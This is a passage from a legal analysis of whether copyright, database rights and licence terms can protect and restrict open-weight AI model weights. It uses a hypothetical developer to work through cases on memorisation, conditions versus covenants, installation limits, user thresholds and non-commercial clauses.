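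That gives Tarn little control over the model. Henderson and Lemley note that the code needed to run weights is relatively simple and users can easily switch to another program that loads the same file. Even if Tarn used an unusual format, others could figure out how it worked and write compatible software. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of a programming interface for a similar purpose was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

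An earlier case about database software suggests that courts would resist attempts to control the weights through copyright in the code. Assessment Technologies owned the copyright in a program that local authorities in Wisconsin used to store property tax data. It tried to stop them from giving the data to WIREdata, a company that served estate agents. The Seventh Circuit ruled in 2003 that copyright in the program gave Assessment Technologies no control over data it had neither created nor collected. Tarn did create its weights, so the comparison is imperfect, but in both cases the owner is using copyright in software to control material that copyright does not protect.

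Even the code may now lack protection if AI wrote it. Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic promote how much of their own software AI writes. According to Tushnet's conference notes, *Panel 5* (2026), the law professor Clark Asay has pointed out that open-source licences presuppose copyrightable code and become much less reliable without it. The precedent of software licences could therefore weaken for software too.

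### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Most concern the copying of works for training, but some also raise the question of whether the finished weights contain copies of those works. Whether the developer owns a copyright in the weights is a separate question, but a developer's arguments on one affect what it can argue on the other.

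Models sometimes memorise a text or image from their training data, encoding it in their weights well enough to reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper report that researchers have extracted copyrighted text word for word from some language models and near-identical passages from others. Extraction is evidence that the weights hold the work in some form. Two European courts considered the legal effect of memorisation in November 2025, a week apart, and reached opposite results.

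Getty Images, a supplier of stock photographs, brought the English case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, so during the trial it dropped its claim over the training. Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs, but argued that they were still infringing copies because Stability had copied photographs to train the model.

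Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be an intangible electronic file, but rejected the rest of its argument. She held that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point, and that these weights never had, being "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She accepted evidence that a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the early versions of the model were a 3.44-gigabyte file, far too small to hold all the images. The experts agreed that models like this can memorise individual pictures, mostly those repeated in the data, but there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's.

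In case its main conclusion was wrong, the High Court also considered whether users import a model's weights into the UK. It found that downloading weights to a computer in the UK would count as importing them, but using Stability's online service would not, because the servers were abroad and the user never received a copy. If a court did recognise copyright in weights, the finding on downloads would help Tarn against a British company that downloaded them without permission.

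Getty has appealed on whether an infringing copy has to contain an actual copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. In giving permission, the judge said this question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for other intangible articles such as software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

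GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The Munich Regional Court found that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs infringed copyright too. This first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA could show its members' lyrics coming out of the model, while Getty had conceded that its pictures were not in the weights. US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the training cases, though he was not working for any clients by July 2026.

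Other writers would more readily treat weights as copies of the works a model has memorised. US law defines a copy as something in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that weights meet this definition because they are stable files from which a memorised work can be recovered, even if a filter stops the model from displaying it. The Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report on training, though Lemley and Cooper remark that the report cited no case in support. US judges have so far rejected only the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

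A developer could try to use memorisation to claim copyright protection for its weights. If Tarn wrote a thousand original stories and trained Tarn-1 until it could reproduce them verbatim, Tarn could argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the stories, which copyright plainly covers. Henderson and Lemley find this approach technically dubious and doubt that any developer would take it to court. Authors and publishers are making the same argument against developers.

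If weights contain copies of works memorised in training, making the model infringed the copyright in those works, unless fair use excuses it. According to Lemley and Cooper, each new download would also infringe, even if nobody ever prompted the model to produce the text. Tarn would invite those claims from every author whose work its model had memorised, and expose its licensees to them. Developers have argued the opposite in court. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI described the reproduction of articles as "highly anomalous" and blamed deceptive prompts.

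A developer that had trained only on its own or properly licensed material could claim copyright in the stories without this conflict. A court might still be reluctant to let it rely on copyright in a thousand planted stories to control how a general-purpose language model is used, for much the same reason the Seventh Circuit gave in the Wisconsin database case.

### Other rights in weights

The EU has a separate right for databases that does not depend on authorship. It protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term. The owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify, and that the right would then extend to retrained versions that kept a substantial part of the original. That would give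 open-weight licences some force against people who had never agreed to them.

The argument faces two obstacles. First, a database must consist of independent items that a user can access individually. Anyone can look up a single weight, but on its own it means nothing to a human reader. The post replies that EU courts define databases broadly, citing a 2015 Court of Justice ruling that a topographical map could qualify because the items only need to have value for some interested party. Second, the investment must go into collecting existing material. In *BHB v William Hill* (2004), a dispute over horse-racing data, the same court excluded money spent on creating the contents. Training seems to create weights, and the post's suggestion that it only structures information already present in the data is strained.

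Only makers based in the EU can hold the EU database right. Meta, Google and Alibaba would get nothing from it, whereas Mistral, a French developer, might. Britain has had its own version since leaving the EU, similarly limited to British makers.

Since 1988, British copyright law has given 50 years of protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A developer that organised and paid for a training run fits that description well, so Britain is the most promising place for Tarn to claim copyright in its weights. The weights would still have to be original and count as a type of work that the statute covers, probably a literary work. Courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, and it is unclear how a work without a human author could meet that definition. In December 2024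 the government consulted on whether to abolish this protection.

Trade secret law can protect weights even if they have no author. It covers information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a hosted model easily qualify, since users see only the model's answers. Publishing a model for anyone to download ends the secrecy and therefore the protection, so trade secret law gives Tarn no claim against the drone manufacturer.

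### Meta's takedown notices

Meta asserted copyright in model weights in 2023. That February it offered its first LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. In March Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub, the code-sharing site, and others under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute that shields websites from liability for their users' infringements if they promptly remove material after a complaint.

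The sender of a takedown notice must identify a copyrighted work and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. No judge checks the claim first, so a notice can succeed even if the copyright behind it is doubtful. But the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the website must then restore the material unless the complainant sues. Henderson and Lemley report that people began to contest Meta's notices as the model spread to more sites, and that Meta eventually gave up. Meta never sued, so no court had to decide whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

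## Conditions, promises and limits on the number of devices

If copyright protects Tarn's weights, which is doubtful, Tarn could sue the laboratory in copyright as well as in contract, and would probably prefer copyright. The Ninth Circuit explained why software owners want this option in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about a computer game. Contract damages are generally limited to the loss the breach caused, whereas copyright also lets the owner claim the infringer's profits or a sum set by statute.

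But copyright law does not enforce every term in a licence. It may well enforce Tarn's limit of 50 machines but leave the ban on weapons targeting to contract law, even though both terms are in the same document and the user accepted them with the same click.

### Conditions and covenants

A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who goes beyond it copies without permission. A covenant is a promise about conduct, and a user who breaks one is liable for breach of contract but still has permission to copy. If Tarn permits copying "onto no more than 50 machines", the number is part of the permission. If Tarn permits copying and separately asks for a yearly report on the research, a laboratory that never sends the report is still licensed.

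US courts worked out much of this distinction in a dispute over Java, a programming technology that Sun Microsystems had licensed to Microsoft. Sun alleged that Microsoft had broken its agreement to keep its version compatible with Sun's standard, and a trial court treated this as copyright infringement and ordered Microsoft to stop. In *Sun v. Microsoft* (1999), the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because the trial court had not first decided whether the compatibility terms limited the licence or were separate promises. An early injunction was then much easier to get for copyright infringement than for breach of contract, because courts presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm but made no such presumption for a breach.

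The Ninth Circuit's rule was that an owner who grants a non-exclusive licence ordinarily gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, unless the licensee acts outside the scope of the licence. When the case returned to the trial court in 2000, the judge held that Microsoft's compatibility obligations were covenants, because Sun had not made the licence depend on them.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) reached the opposite result and matters more for AI, because the software was free. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model railways. Katzer copied, modified and redistributed some of its files without describing the changes or including the licensing information, both of which the project's Artistic License required. According to Stanford CIS, the trial court thought these failures could only be a breach of contract, partly because the licence was "intentionally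 broad". The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed and sent the case back.

The result depended largely on the licence's wording. Filewrapper, a legal blog, points out that the Artistic License's stated purpose was to set out "the conditions under which a Package may be copied". The licence granted the rights to copy, modify and distribute "provided that" the user met its requirements, and Californian contract law treats that phrase as creating a condition. The court also recognised that a free licence can have economic value to protect, since a developer can gain users, improvements and reputation by giving software away, an argument Tarn could also make for its model.

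When a licence leaves it unclear whether a term is a condition or a covenant (a promise), courts presume it is a covenant, because a single breach of a condition can end the user's whole permission. Many AI licences do little to overcome this presumption. They grant broad rights in one clause and list in another what the user "shall" or "must not" do, which is the language of promises.

### The two steps in the World of Warcraft case

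Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* had about ten million subscribers, who installed a program on their own computers and connected to Blizzard's servers. They had to accept terms that banned bots, which are programs that play the game automatically. Michael Donnelly wrote a bot called Glider that played the early levels while the user was away, and his company, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences for it. Blizzard said it had received 465,000 complaints about bots in just over three years.

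Blizzard argued that MDY was liable for helping players to infringe copyright, so it first had to show that the players themselves infringed. Both sides accepted that a computer copies the game into its working memory whenever someone plays. Players needed permission to make that copy. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider had broken a limit on that permission, so every session was an infringement. The trial court agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed its finding of copyright infringement.

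The first question was whether the term limited the licence. The ban appeared in a section headed "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in the section made the licence depend on obeying the ban, and the judges held that the heading alone was not enough. Under Delaware law, which Blizzard had chosen for its terms, courts generally read an ambiguous term as a covenant.

The second question was whether the breach involved an act that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. The court borrowed an earlier case's example of a publisher who lets someone make a single copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't give the owner a right to control reading.

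The court sorted Blizzard's other terms in the same way. A player who adapted the game without consent would infringe copyright, since adaptation is one of the owner's exclusive rights, but one who harassed others with unwanted messages would only break the terms. Glider neither altered nor copied the game's code, so breaking the ban on bots, like harassing other players, was not infringement.

The judges suggested one possible exception. They wrote that a user who keeps using a program without making required payments "arguably" infringes. Paying is not an act that copyright controls, but they reasoned that payment has a special connection to every commercial copyright licence.

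### Running a model for a forbidden purpose

Tarn would make Blizzard's argument against the start-up. Answering customers' email with Tarn-1 requires loading the weights into memory, which makes a copy, and Tarn permitted copies only for research. On this argument, nearly every breach of a use restriction on an open-weight model would infringe copyright, because nobody can run a model without loading it.

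The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning for games because it would let any software owner turn conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence depend on avoiding that conduct. Owners would then have far greater rights than Congress had given them. So Tarn could not turn its weapons ban into a copyright condition simply by calling it one. The ban concerns what somebody does with the model's answers, and the copy in memory is the same whatever they are used for.

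Tarn has a better argument for the research limit, which it could present as defining which copies it permits. Two earlier rulings that the court cited support this argument. In one, a builder licensed to use an architect's plans used them for a project that the licence did not cover. In the other, a hotel had permission to perform songs from a musical, but the permission excluded performances with scenes from the film. In both cases the defendant did an act that copyright reserves to the owner, and the purpose or setting of the act put it outside the licence.

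The start-up's position could then depend on how it obtained its copy. If it downloaded Tarn-1 to build a customer service product, the download itself was a copy that Tarn had never allowed, as in the builder's case. If it downloaded the model for genuine research and put the same file to commercial use a year later, the only new copies might be the temporary ones in memory, and its position would be closer to that of a Glider user. No court has drawn this distinction for model weights, and it would be an awkward one because two companies doing the same thing could face quite different claims.

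These rulings bind federal courts within the Ninth Circuit, where many AI developers are based. Courts elsewhere can treat the second step, whether the breach involved an exclusive right, differently. The Federal Circuit did not consider it separately in the largest recent case on conditions, which concerned the US Navy, though the Navy had plainly made copies.

The copyright argument hardly applies to hosted models, because a customer who breaks the acceptable-use policy has not copied any part of the model. The provider has to rely on contract or close the account.

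### Licensed copies and owned copies

Even a well-drafted condition may fail if the user owns their copy of the program. US law lets an owner make any copy that is "an essential step" in using the program on a machine, including the one in memory, so the owner doesn't need the publisher's permission to run it and there is no permission for the condition to limit.

The main test of whether a customer owns a copy of software comes from *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). Timothy Vernor bought copies of Autodesk's design software from an architecture firm and resold them on eBay. The firm's licence forbade transfer without Autodesk's consent. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the publisher states that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. The firm had therefore never owned the copies and could not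 pass ownership to Vernor.

Three months later the same court applied the test to *World of Warcraft*. Blizzard kept title to the software, limited its use to non-commercial entertainment and could alter it remotely. A player who wanted to transfer the game had to hand over the packaging, delete every copy and find a recipient who accepted the terms. The court held that the players were licensees, so they could not rely on the owner's right to run the program.

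Labelling a transfer a licence does not always make it one. National Law Review's *Recent Cases Should Make Software Licensors Review Their Distribution Methods* discusses these two rulings alongside *UMG v. Augusto*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in the same period. Universal Music had sent reviewers and radio stations free promotional CDs labelled as only licensed. It did not track the discs or require their return. The court held that the recipients owned the discs and that Troy Augusto could lawfully resell them.

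The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is more favourable to customers. Midpage's case summary *4dd Holdings, LLC v. United States* lists two of the court's rulings, *Krause v. Titleserv* and *Universal Instruments*. In *Krause*, a company had paid a consultant to write programs for its business, kept them on its own server and could use them indefinitely. The court found that the company owned its copies, although it had no formal title to them. A publisher's reservation of title therefore matters less in New York than in California.

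Tarn-1 fits the Californian test less well than Autodesk's software does. Tarn grants a licence and restricts use, but open-weight licences commonly let people pass the model on if they include the terms. It is doubtful whether that restricts transfer "significantly", as the test requires. The freedom to pass the model on could help the start-up argue that it owns its copy and can load it for any purpose, which would leave Tarn with only a contract claim.

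The start-up would still have to show that weights are a computer program, since the owner's right to run covers only programs. The statute defines a program as "a set of statements or instructions" that a computer uses to bring about a result. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as containing the "series of instructions that convert inputs into outputs", which would help the start-up. If a court instead treated weights as data, the start-up would have to rely on fair use or the terms of its licence.

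Oracle sold its database software under non-transferable licences in blocks of 25 users, and UsedSoft bought licences that customers no longer needed and resold them. Under the EU ruling in *UsedSoft*, a permanent licence for a one-off fee is a sale, so Oracle could not prevent the resale, and the new customer could make the copies needed to run the program.

The court limited resale in two ways. Sellers had to make their own copy unusable when they resold it, and a customer who had bought a licence for more users than it needed could not sell the surplus and keep using the rest. So even a customer who had bought its copy outright could not increase the number of copies in use.

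Tarn charges nothing for its downloads, so they do not fit the court's definition of a sale. The ruling is more likely to help a company that paid once for a permanent commercial licence, if a court accepts that weights are a program under the EU's Software Directive. Even without a sale, the Directive lets a lawful acquirer make the copies needed to use a program for its intended purpose, but a contract can restrict this, as Tarn's machine limit would.

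### Limits on machines

A limit on the number of devices avoids most of these difficulties. Installing a program on another computer makes another copy, so exceeding the limit is an act that copyright controls. Owning a copy gives the user little help, because the right to run it on a machine does not obviously extend to making eighty copies from it.

In *Wall Data Incorporated v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006), the Ninth Circuit applied this to a user with a sympathetic explanation. The department bought 3,663 licences for RUMBA, a set of programs that let personal computers read data held on other systems. It was opening a large new jail and did not yet know where employees would be working, so to save time it set up one hard drive with all the software and copied it onto the other computers. By mid-2001, RUMBA Office was on 6,007 machines, though passwords limited how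 many people could use it. The department claimed that the number of possible users never exceeded the number of licences.

Wall Data's licence allowed each copy on a "single designated computer". The department argued that its copying was fair use and an essential step in running the software. A jury found infringement and awarded $210,000, and the trial judge added $516,271 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result. The department had made exact copies, used them for the purpose Wall Data sold them for, and gained a flexibility it could have bargained for but did not. It had paid $87.61 for each of its first 2,000 RUMBA Office licences, which gave a clear price for what Wall Data had lost.

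Tarn's claim against the laboratory is similar, since the licence permits 50 machines and the laboratory uses 80. If the licence limits installations, the laboratory could not defend itself by showing that no more than 50 machines were ever busy at once. That would be a good defence if the licence limited simultaneous use.

A seat licence covers one computer, while a floating licence limits how many people can use the software at the same time. The difference was central to a dispute between Bitmanagement, a German maker of three-dimensional graphics software, and the US Navy. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 seat licences through a reseller. It then wanted to make the program available across its whole network without paying for every computer. In emails, the two sides agreed to manage the licences with Flexera, a tracking program that would cap the number of simultaneous users.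 They never signed a contract with each other.

From July 2013 the Navy installed the program on more than 429,000 computers. Each copy consisted of a standalone program and a browser plugin, and Flexera did not monitor the plugin. The trial court found that Bitmanagement had impliedly permitted the mass installation and that the Navy was therefore not liable.

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit majority accepted that the Navy had implied permission to copy the software, but held that it had broken a condition of that permission by failing to track use. The majority presumed that licence terms are covenants, but treated tracking as a condition because the only feasible reason for a company to allow unlimited free copying was that tracking would show how many licences the Navy needed to buy. Tracking also had to start with the first installation to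 be of any use. Judge Newman agreed that the Navy had infringed, but found no permission, express or implied, for hundreds of thousands of copies.

After winning on liability, Bitmanagement sought $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400, but the trial court awarded $154,400. The Federal Circuit upheld that award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* (2025). It held that damages should reflect the licence the two sides would have negotiated at the start, which they would have based mainly on use because they had already moved from seats to a floating licence. The court distinguished *Thoroughbred v. Dice*, in which another appeals court had required payment for unused copies because the contract set a fee for every copy.

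Automatic copying has since made the numbers larger. The US government licensed TETRA, a data-sharing program, for 64 processor cores and 50 users. Its contractor repeatedly cloned and backed up virtual computers that contained the program. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. 4DD, which owned the program, sought $3 billion to $5 billion, based on the agreed rates. The court awarded about $12.7 million and gave no value to the copies in working memory.

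The government defended its backups by arguing that it owned its copies. According to PubKGroup, which reports on public contract law, the trial court rejected this in 2022 because the government was only a licensee. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit agreed in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026) that the trial court could estimate a fair price instead of applying the contract rates. But it set aside part of the award because the trial court had taken into account that the government later abandoned the project. Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026) reported that 4DD had asked for a rehearing by September.

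AI models run much like TETRA. A company serving a model to many users often has software that starts new copies when traffic rises and deletes them when it falls. The laboratory could go past 50 machines overnight without anyone deciding to. Each new machine would probably count as an infringement, but a court that follows these rulings could value it at very little.

Tarn should also define what it is counting. An operator may have to split a very large model's weights across several machines, so eight servers might run a single copy, while one powerful server could run several copies of a small model. 4DD's contract counted processor cores for one component and individual users for another. If a licence limits "machines" without defining the word, the parties may dispute its meaning, and the ambiguity could make a court more likely to read the limit as a covenant.

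Limits on the kind of computer can also be enforceable. Apple licensed its Mac operating system only for Apple computers, but Psystar sold cheaper computers with the system already installed from a modified master copy. The trial court found infringement, even though Psystar included a purchased copy of the system with each computer. On appeal, in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), Psystar argued that Apple was misusing its copyright by tying the software to its own hardware. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, since Apple's terms did not stop anyone from developing a rival operating system.

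German law has treated limits on machines as a question of fair contract terms. In 2002 the Federal Court of Justice considered a CPU clause, which ties software to a particular computer. It required customers who had the software for a limited period to agree on a further fee before moving it to a more powerful computer or using it on additional ones. The court held that the clause did not unreasonably disadvantage the customer. A faster computer lets the customer get more out of the program, and the supplier has a legitimate interest in sharing that gain.

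The ruling concerned software that the customer had only for a limited time, as with a rental. A similar clause is more open to challenge if the customer has bought the software permanently, because an owner can normally expect to move a program to a new computer. Tarn's licence is free and has no end date, so it fits neither pattern well. But its limit is milder than a CPU clause. It limits only the number of machines, so the laboratory can replace all 50 with faster ones without asking.

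### Limits on users and revenue

The scale limits in AI licences usually depend on a company's customers or revenue instead of its machines. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a consultancy's survey of licences as of September 2026, shows how much these thresholds vary:

| Model | Threshold | When it applies | Effect on a company above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 700 million monthly users across the company's products | Once, for the month before the model's release | Must ask Meta for a licence |
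| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | 100 million monthly users across the company's products | Once, for the month before the model's release | Must ask Tencent for a licence |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100 million monthly users of the product | At any time | Must ask Alibaba for a licence |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | At any time | Must display "Kimi K2" in the product |
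| MiniMax-M2 | 100 million monthly users or $30 million in yearly recurring revenue | At any time | Must display "MiniMax M2" in the product |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $20 million in group revenue over 12 months, for businesses that sell access to models | At any time | Must make a separate agreement before commercial use |

None of these thresholds depends on the number of copies. A bank with two million customers could install Llama 4 on ten thousand servers without Meta's permission, while a social network with 800 million users when the model came out would have needed permission for one server. The cases about extra installations therefore do not apply directly. Whether copyright supports a threshold depends on what happens to a company's permission to use the model when the company is above that threshold.

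Meta has the strongest position. A company that had more than 700 million users when Llama 4 was released cannot exercise any rights under the standard licence until Meta grants them. The company's first download is therefore an unlicensed copy, which satisfies both of the Ninth Circuit's steps without Meta having to argue about purposes or memory. Meta applies the test only once, so a company that was below the threshold at release keeps its permission if it later grows past it. Tencent's clause works similarly.

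A threshold that a company crosses after installing the model is harder to enforce through copyright. Suppose a start-up installs Qwen2.5-72B when it has a thousand users and passes 100 million three years later. Its existing copies were lawful when it made them. The licence provides that a company above the threshold "shall request a license from us", which sounds like a promise. Alibaba would argue that the original permission covered only products below the threshold, so every copy the start-up now makes on a new server is unlicensed. The presumption in favour of covenants would help the start-up.

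Moonshot's K3 term is firmer because it requires the separate agreement before any commercial use. The term is meant to make large sellers of model access pay, so Moonshot could also cite the Ninth Circuit's suggestion that using software without paying for it may infringe. But in the Navy case, the Federal Circuit remarked that courts typically treat payment as a covenant, since a customer can pay at any time after the contract begins. Neither case was about unpaid fees. Moonshot would have a much stronger case against a seller that knew it was above the limit and kept installing K3 on new servers than against one that had merely stopped paying.

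*Jacobsen* is a partial precedent for the duty to display "Kimi K2", because the court enforced terms about credit and licensing information through copyright. But Katzer had left that information out of copies he distributed, so his breach was part of an act that copyright controls. A company offering a chatbot built on K2 may distribute no copies, and its breach would be leaving the name off a web page. Under Moonshot's clause, the company "shall prominently display" the name, and the permission to use and modify the model continues whatever the company's size. On the Ninth Circuit's test, the duty is probably a covenant. Moonshot could still sue for breach of contract if the company had agreed to the licence, but it would have to put a value on the missing name.

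## Non-commercial and educational-use clauses

A user who has accepted a non-commercial clause can still argue that it does not cover what they did. Tarn's start-up might call its work on customers' email a trial and argue that a trial is research. Some clauses depend on who the user is, so no company can comply, whatever it does with the model. Others depend on the purpose of the use, so a company can comply if it isn't trying to make money from the activity, and a charity can be in breach if it is. A clause can also depend on what the work leads to, and exclude work that results in a commercial product, especially one that competes with the licensor's. Licences often mix these tests, and much of the litigation has been about which test the wording supports.

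### The Creative Commons wording

Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes free standard licences for creative and academic works. Three of its six licences allow use only for non-commercial purposes, which they define as purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Some AI developers have used these licences for their models. Cohere, a Canadian company, released the weights of its Command R model under one of them.

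Under Creative Commons' guidance page *NonCommercial interpretation*, whether a use is non-commercial depends on its purpose, not on who the user is. A company may use a work under a NonCommercial licence if the use is not primarily commercial, and a university or charity has no automatic right to use one. The definition includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce. Apart from a provision on file sharing, it does not list permitted and forbidden uses, because Creative Commons thought a complete list was impossible.

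The organisation has not always explained its licences this way. In April 2005 its general counsel told a mailing list that the drafters had meant "any use in a for-profit environment", and that the test was whether the user's primary motive was profit (Garlick, *Intended Meaning of "Non-Commercial"*). The current guidance rejects this focus on the user, on the ground that treating every use by a for-profit company as commercial conflicts with the plain wording. It also says that explanations a licensor posts alongside the licence never become part of it, so a developer who released weights under this licence and then announced in an FAQ that all corporate use was commercial would probably gain little.

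Non-commercial limits also apply to adaptations. Creative Commons gives the example of a video built around a song under a non-commercial licence. Nobody may use the video as a whole commercially, even if the pictures are under a freer licence. A company that fine-tunes a non-commercial model (trains it further on its own data) would face the same limit on the new version.

Creative Commons licences control only acts that need permission under copyright or similar rights, such as the EU database right. If model weights have no such protection, a developer who relies on one of these licences has probably restricted nobody. Tarn's own licence also contains promises, so Tarn could still sue the start-up for breach of contract.

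### Paying someone else to make the copies

Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, sells a school mathematics course called Eureka Math in print and offers it free online under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. School districts took the files to FedEx print shops and paid for copies. Great Minds wanted royalties from FedEx, which profited from the work. FedEx accepted that its copying was commercial and would have exceeded the licence if FedEx had been the licensee. Great Minds accepted that the schools' own use was non-commercial.

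In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Servs., Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit held that FedEx had not infringed because it acted only on the schools' behalf. Great Minds relied on a clause that automatically offers the licence to every recipient of the work, and argued that FedEx became a licensee when it received the files. The court reasoned that this would also make every teacher who handled the worksheets a separate licensee. Schools can act only through other people, and the licence did not distinguish a school's staff from a print shop. The court added that a licensor who wants to stop users from hiring outside help must say so in the licence.

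Great Minds cited two earlier cases in which copy shops had lost to publishers. The Second Circuit distinguished them partly because those shops had sold ready-made copies, whereas FedEx sold a copying service. The cases also concerned fair use, which FedEx did not claim.

Office Depot had been paying Great Minds royalties for the same kind of work but stopped after a trial court ruled for FedEx, according to Frederic Borel's *Copyright Infringement* (2019), a blog digest of the case. Office Depot had also sent representatives to advertise its copying services to schools that used the course. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Office Depot in *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019). The court pointed out that under the publisher's reading of the licence, a teacher could pay to use a copier in an Office Depot shop but could not have an employee make the copies, as Education Week (2019) reported.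 The same reading would let a school have its teachers make the copies but not pay a high school student to do it.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in February 2020, according to Creative Commons' *U.S. Appellate Court Enforces CC's Interpretation of NonCommercial*. Licensing lawyer Heather Meeker observed in *Creative Commons Non-Commercial Does Not Exclude Copy-for-Hire* (2020) that the same issue comes up regularly with open-source software.

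### The German broadcaster

A German photographer published a picture of a demonstration on Flickr under an older Creative Commons non-commercial licence. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, used it in an article on its website, with the photographer's name and a link to the licence below the picture. The photographer sued, and the trial court held that the broadcaster had broken the licence because only purely private use counted as non-commercial, according to Raab's *OLG Köln rules that publication of photo on Deutschlandradio website...* (2015).

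The Cologne Court of Appeal rejected that reading in its *Urteil vom 31.10.2014* (2014). It held that the test was the particular use, so the broadcaster's non-profit status did not settle the issue. But the judges could not tell from the licence whether this use was commercial. German households and businesses pay a compulsory fee for public broadcasting, which the court regarded as payment for the programmes and the website. A Creative Commons brochure supported both interpretations. In a Creative Commons survey, respondents rated the activities of government bodies between 65 and 75 on a scale from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial).

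The court therefore applied the German Civil Code's rule that doubts about standard terms count against the party who imposed them. The photographer had not written the licence, but he had chosen it for his picture. The broadcaster could reasonably read the clause as allowing use that brought it no direct financial gain, so the court accepted that reading.

Deutschlandradio still lost because it had cropped the picture and cut off the photographer's name in the corner. The licence required users to keep such notices and ended automatically on any breach. The court ordered the broadcaster not to publish the cropped picture without the photographer's consent. But it valued non-commercial use of a free picture at zero, so he recovered only €482.13 of his legal costs.

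If German law applied to Tarn's licence, this rule would help the start-up even if the research limit survived a challenge for vagueness, because a licensor who leaves "research" undefined risks a generous reading. US courts have a similar principle, but they often look for the term's ordinary meaning first and find no ambiguity to resolve.

### Educational versions of software

Adobe sold students and teachers cheaper versions of programs such as Photoshop and PageMaker. It distributed them through approved resellers, who had agreed to supply only educational users. One Stop Micro, a hardware and software trader, acquired copies that approved resellers had received from Adobe. It cut open the plastic wrapping on about half of them, peeled off the stickers that read "EDUCATION VERSION — Academic ID Required", rewrapped the boxes and sold them as full retail versions.

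In *Adobe Systems Inc. v. One Stop Micro, Inc.* (2000), One Stop argued that the first-sale rule protected it because Adobe had sold the copies to the resellers who supplied One Stop. The resellers' contract with Adobe did use words such as "purchase" and "owned", but a federal trial court in California found the contract ambiguous and looked at industry practice. It concluded that Adobe had only licensed the software and that One Stop was liable for copyright infringement. Although One Stop had signed nothing with Adobe, the court held it to the same limits as the resellers.

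Adobe's restriction concerned who could receive a copy of Photoshop, so the court did not have to consider what buyers did with it. Because copyright reserves distribution to the owner, an educational limit of this kind is much easier to enforce through copyright than one that depends on what a customer does at home. If Tarn let universities pass its model only to other universities, a professor who gave a copy to a company would be distributing it without permission, assuming that copyright protects the weights.

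The One Stop decision is a limited precedent. Another court soon distinguished it because One Stop had tampered with the packaging, according to WilmerHale's *Is the Transfer of Software a License or a Sale?*. The One Stop judge ruled for Adobe again in *Adobe Systems, Inc. v. Stargate Software Inc* (2002), which also concerned educational software. Both are trial court rulings that predate *Vernor*, and a court today would begin with *Vernor*'s test of who owns the copy.

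### The SAS Learning Edition

The longest dispute over a limited-use licence involved the Learning Edition, a cheap program for students from SAS Institute. SAS Institute, a North Carolina company, sells software for analysing large data sets. Its customers write instructions in a language also called SAS, and they need software such as the company's to run them. The Learning Edition had the same general functions as the full product but could process only a limited amount of data. To install it, a customer had to click "Yes" to a licence that allowed use for "non-production purposes only" and banned reverse engineering.

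World Programming, a British company, saw a market for software that could run customers' existing SAS programs without SAS's own product. It acquired twelve copies of the Learning Edition between 2003 and 2009. Its developers ran the same programs in the Learning Edition and in their own software, then changed their own code to make the results more alike. They never saw SAS's source code. Several SAS customers switched to World Programming, and SAS sued in England in September 2009 and in North Carolina four months later.

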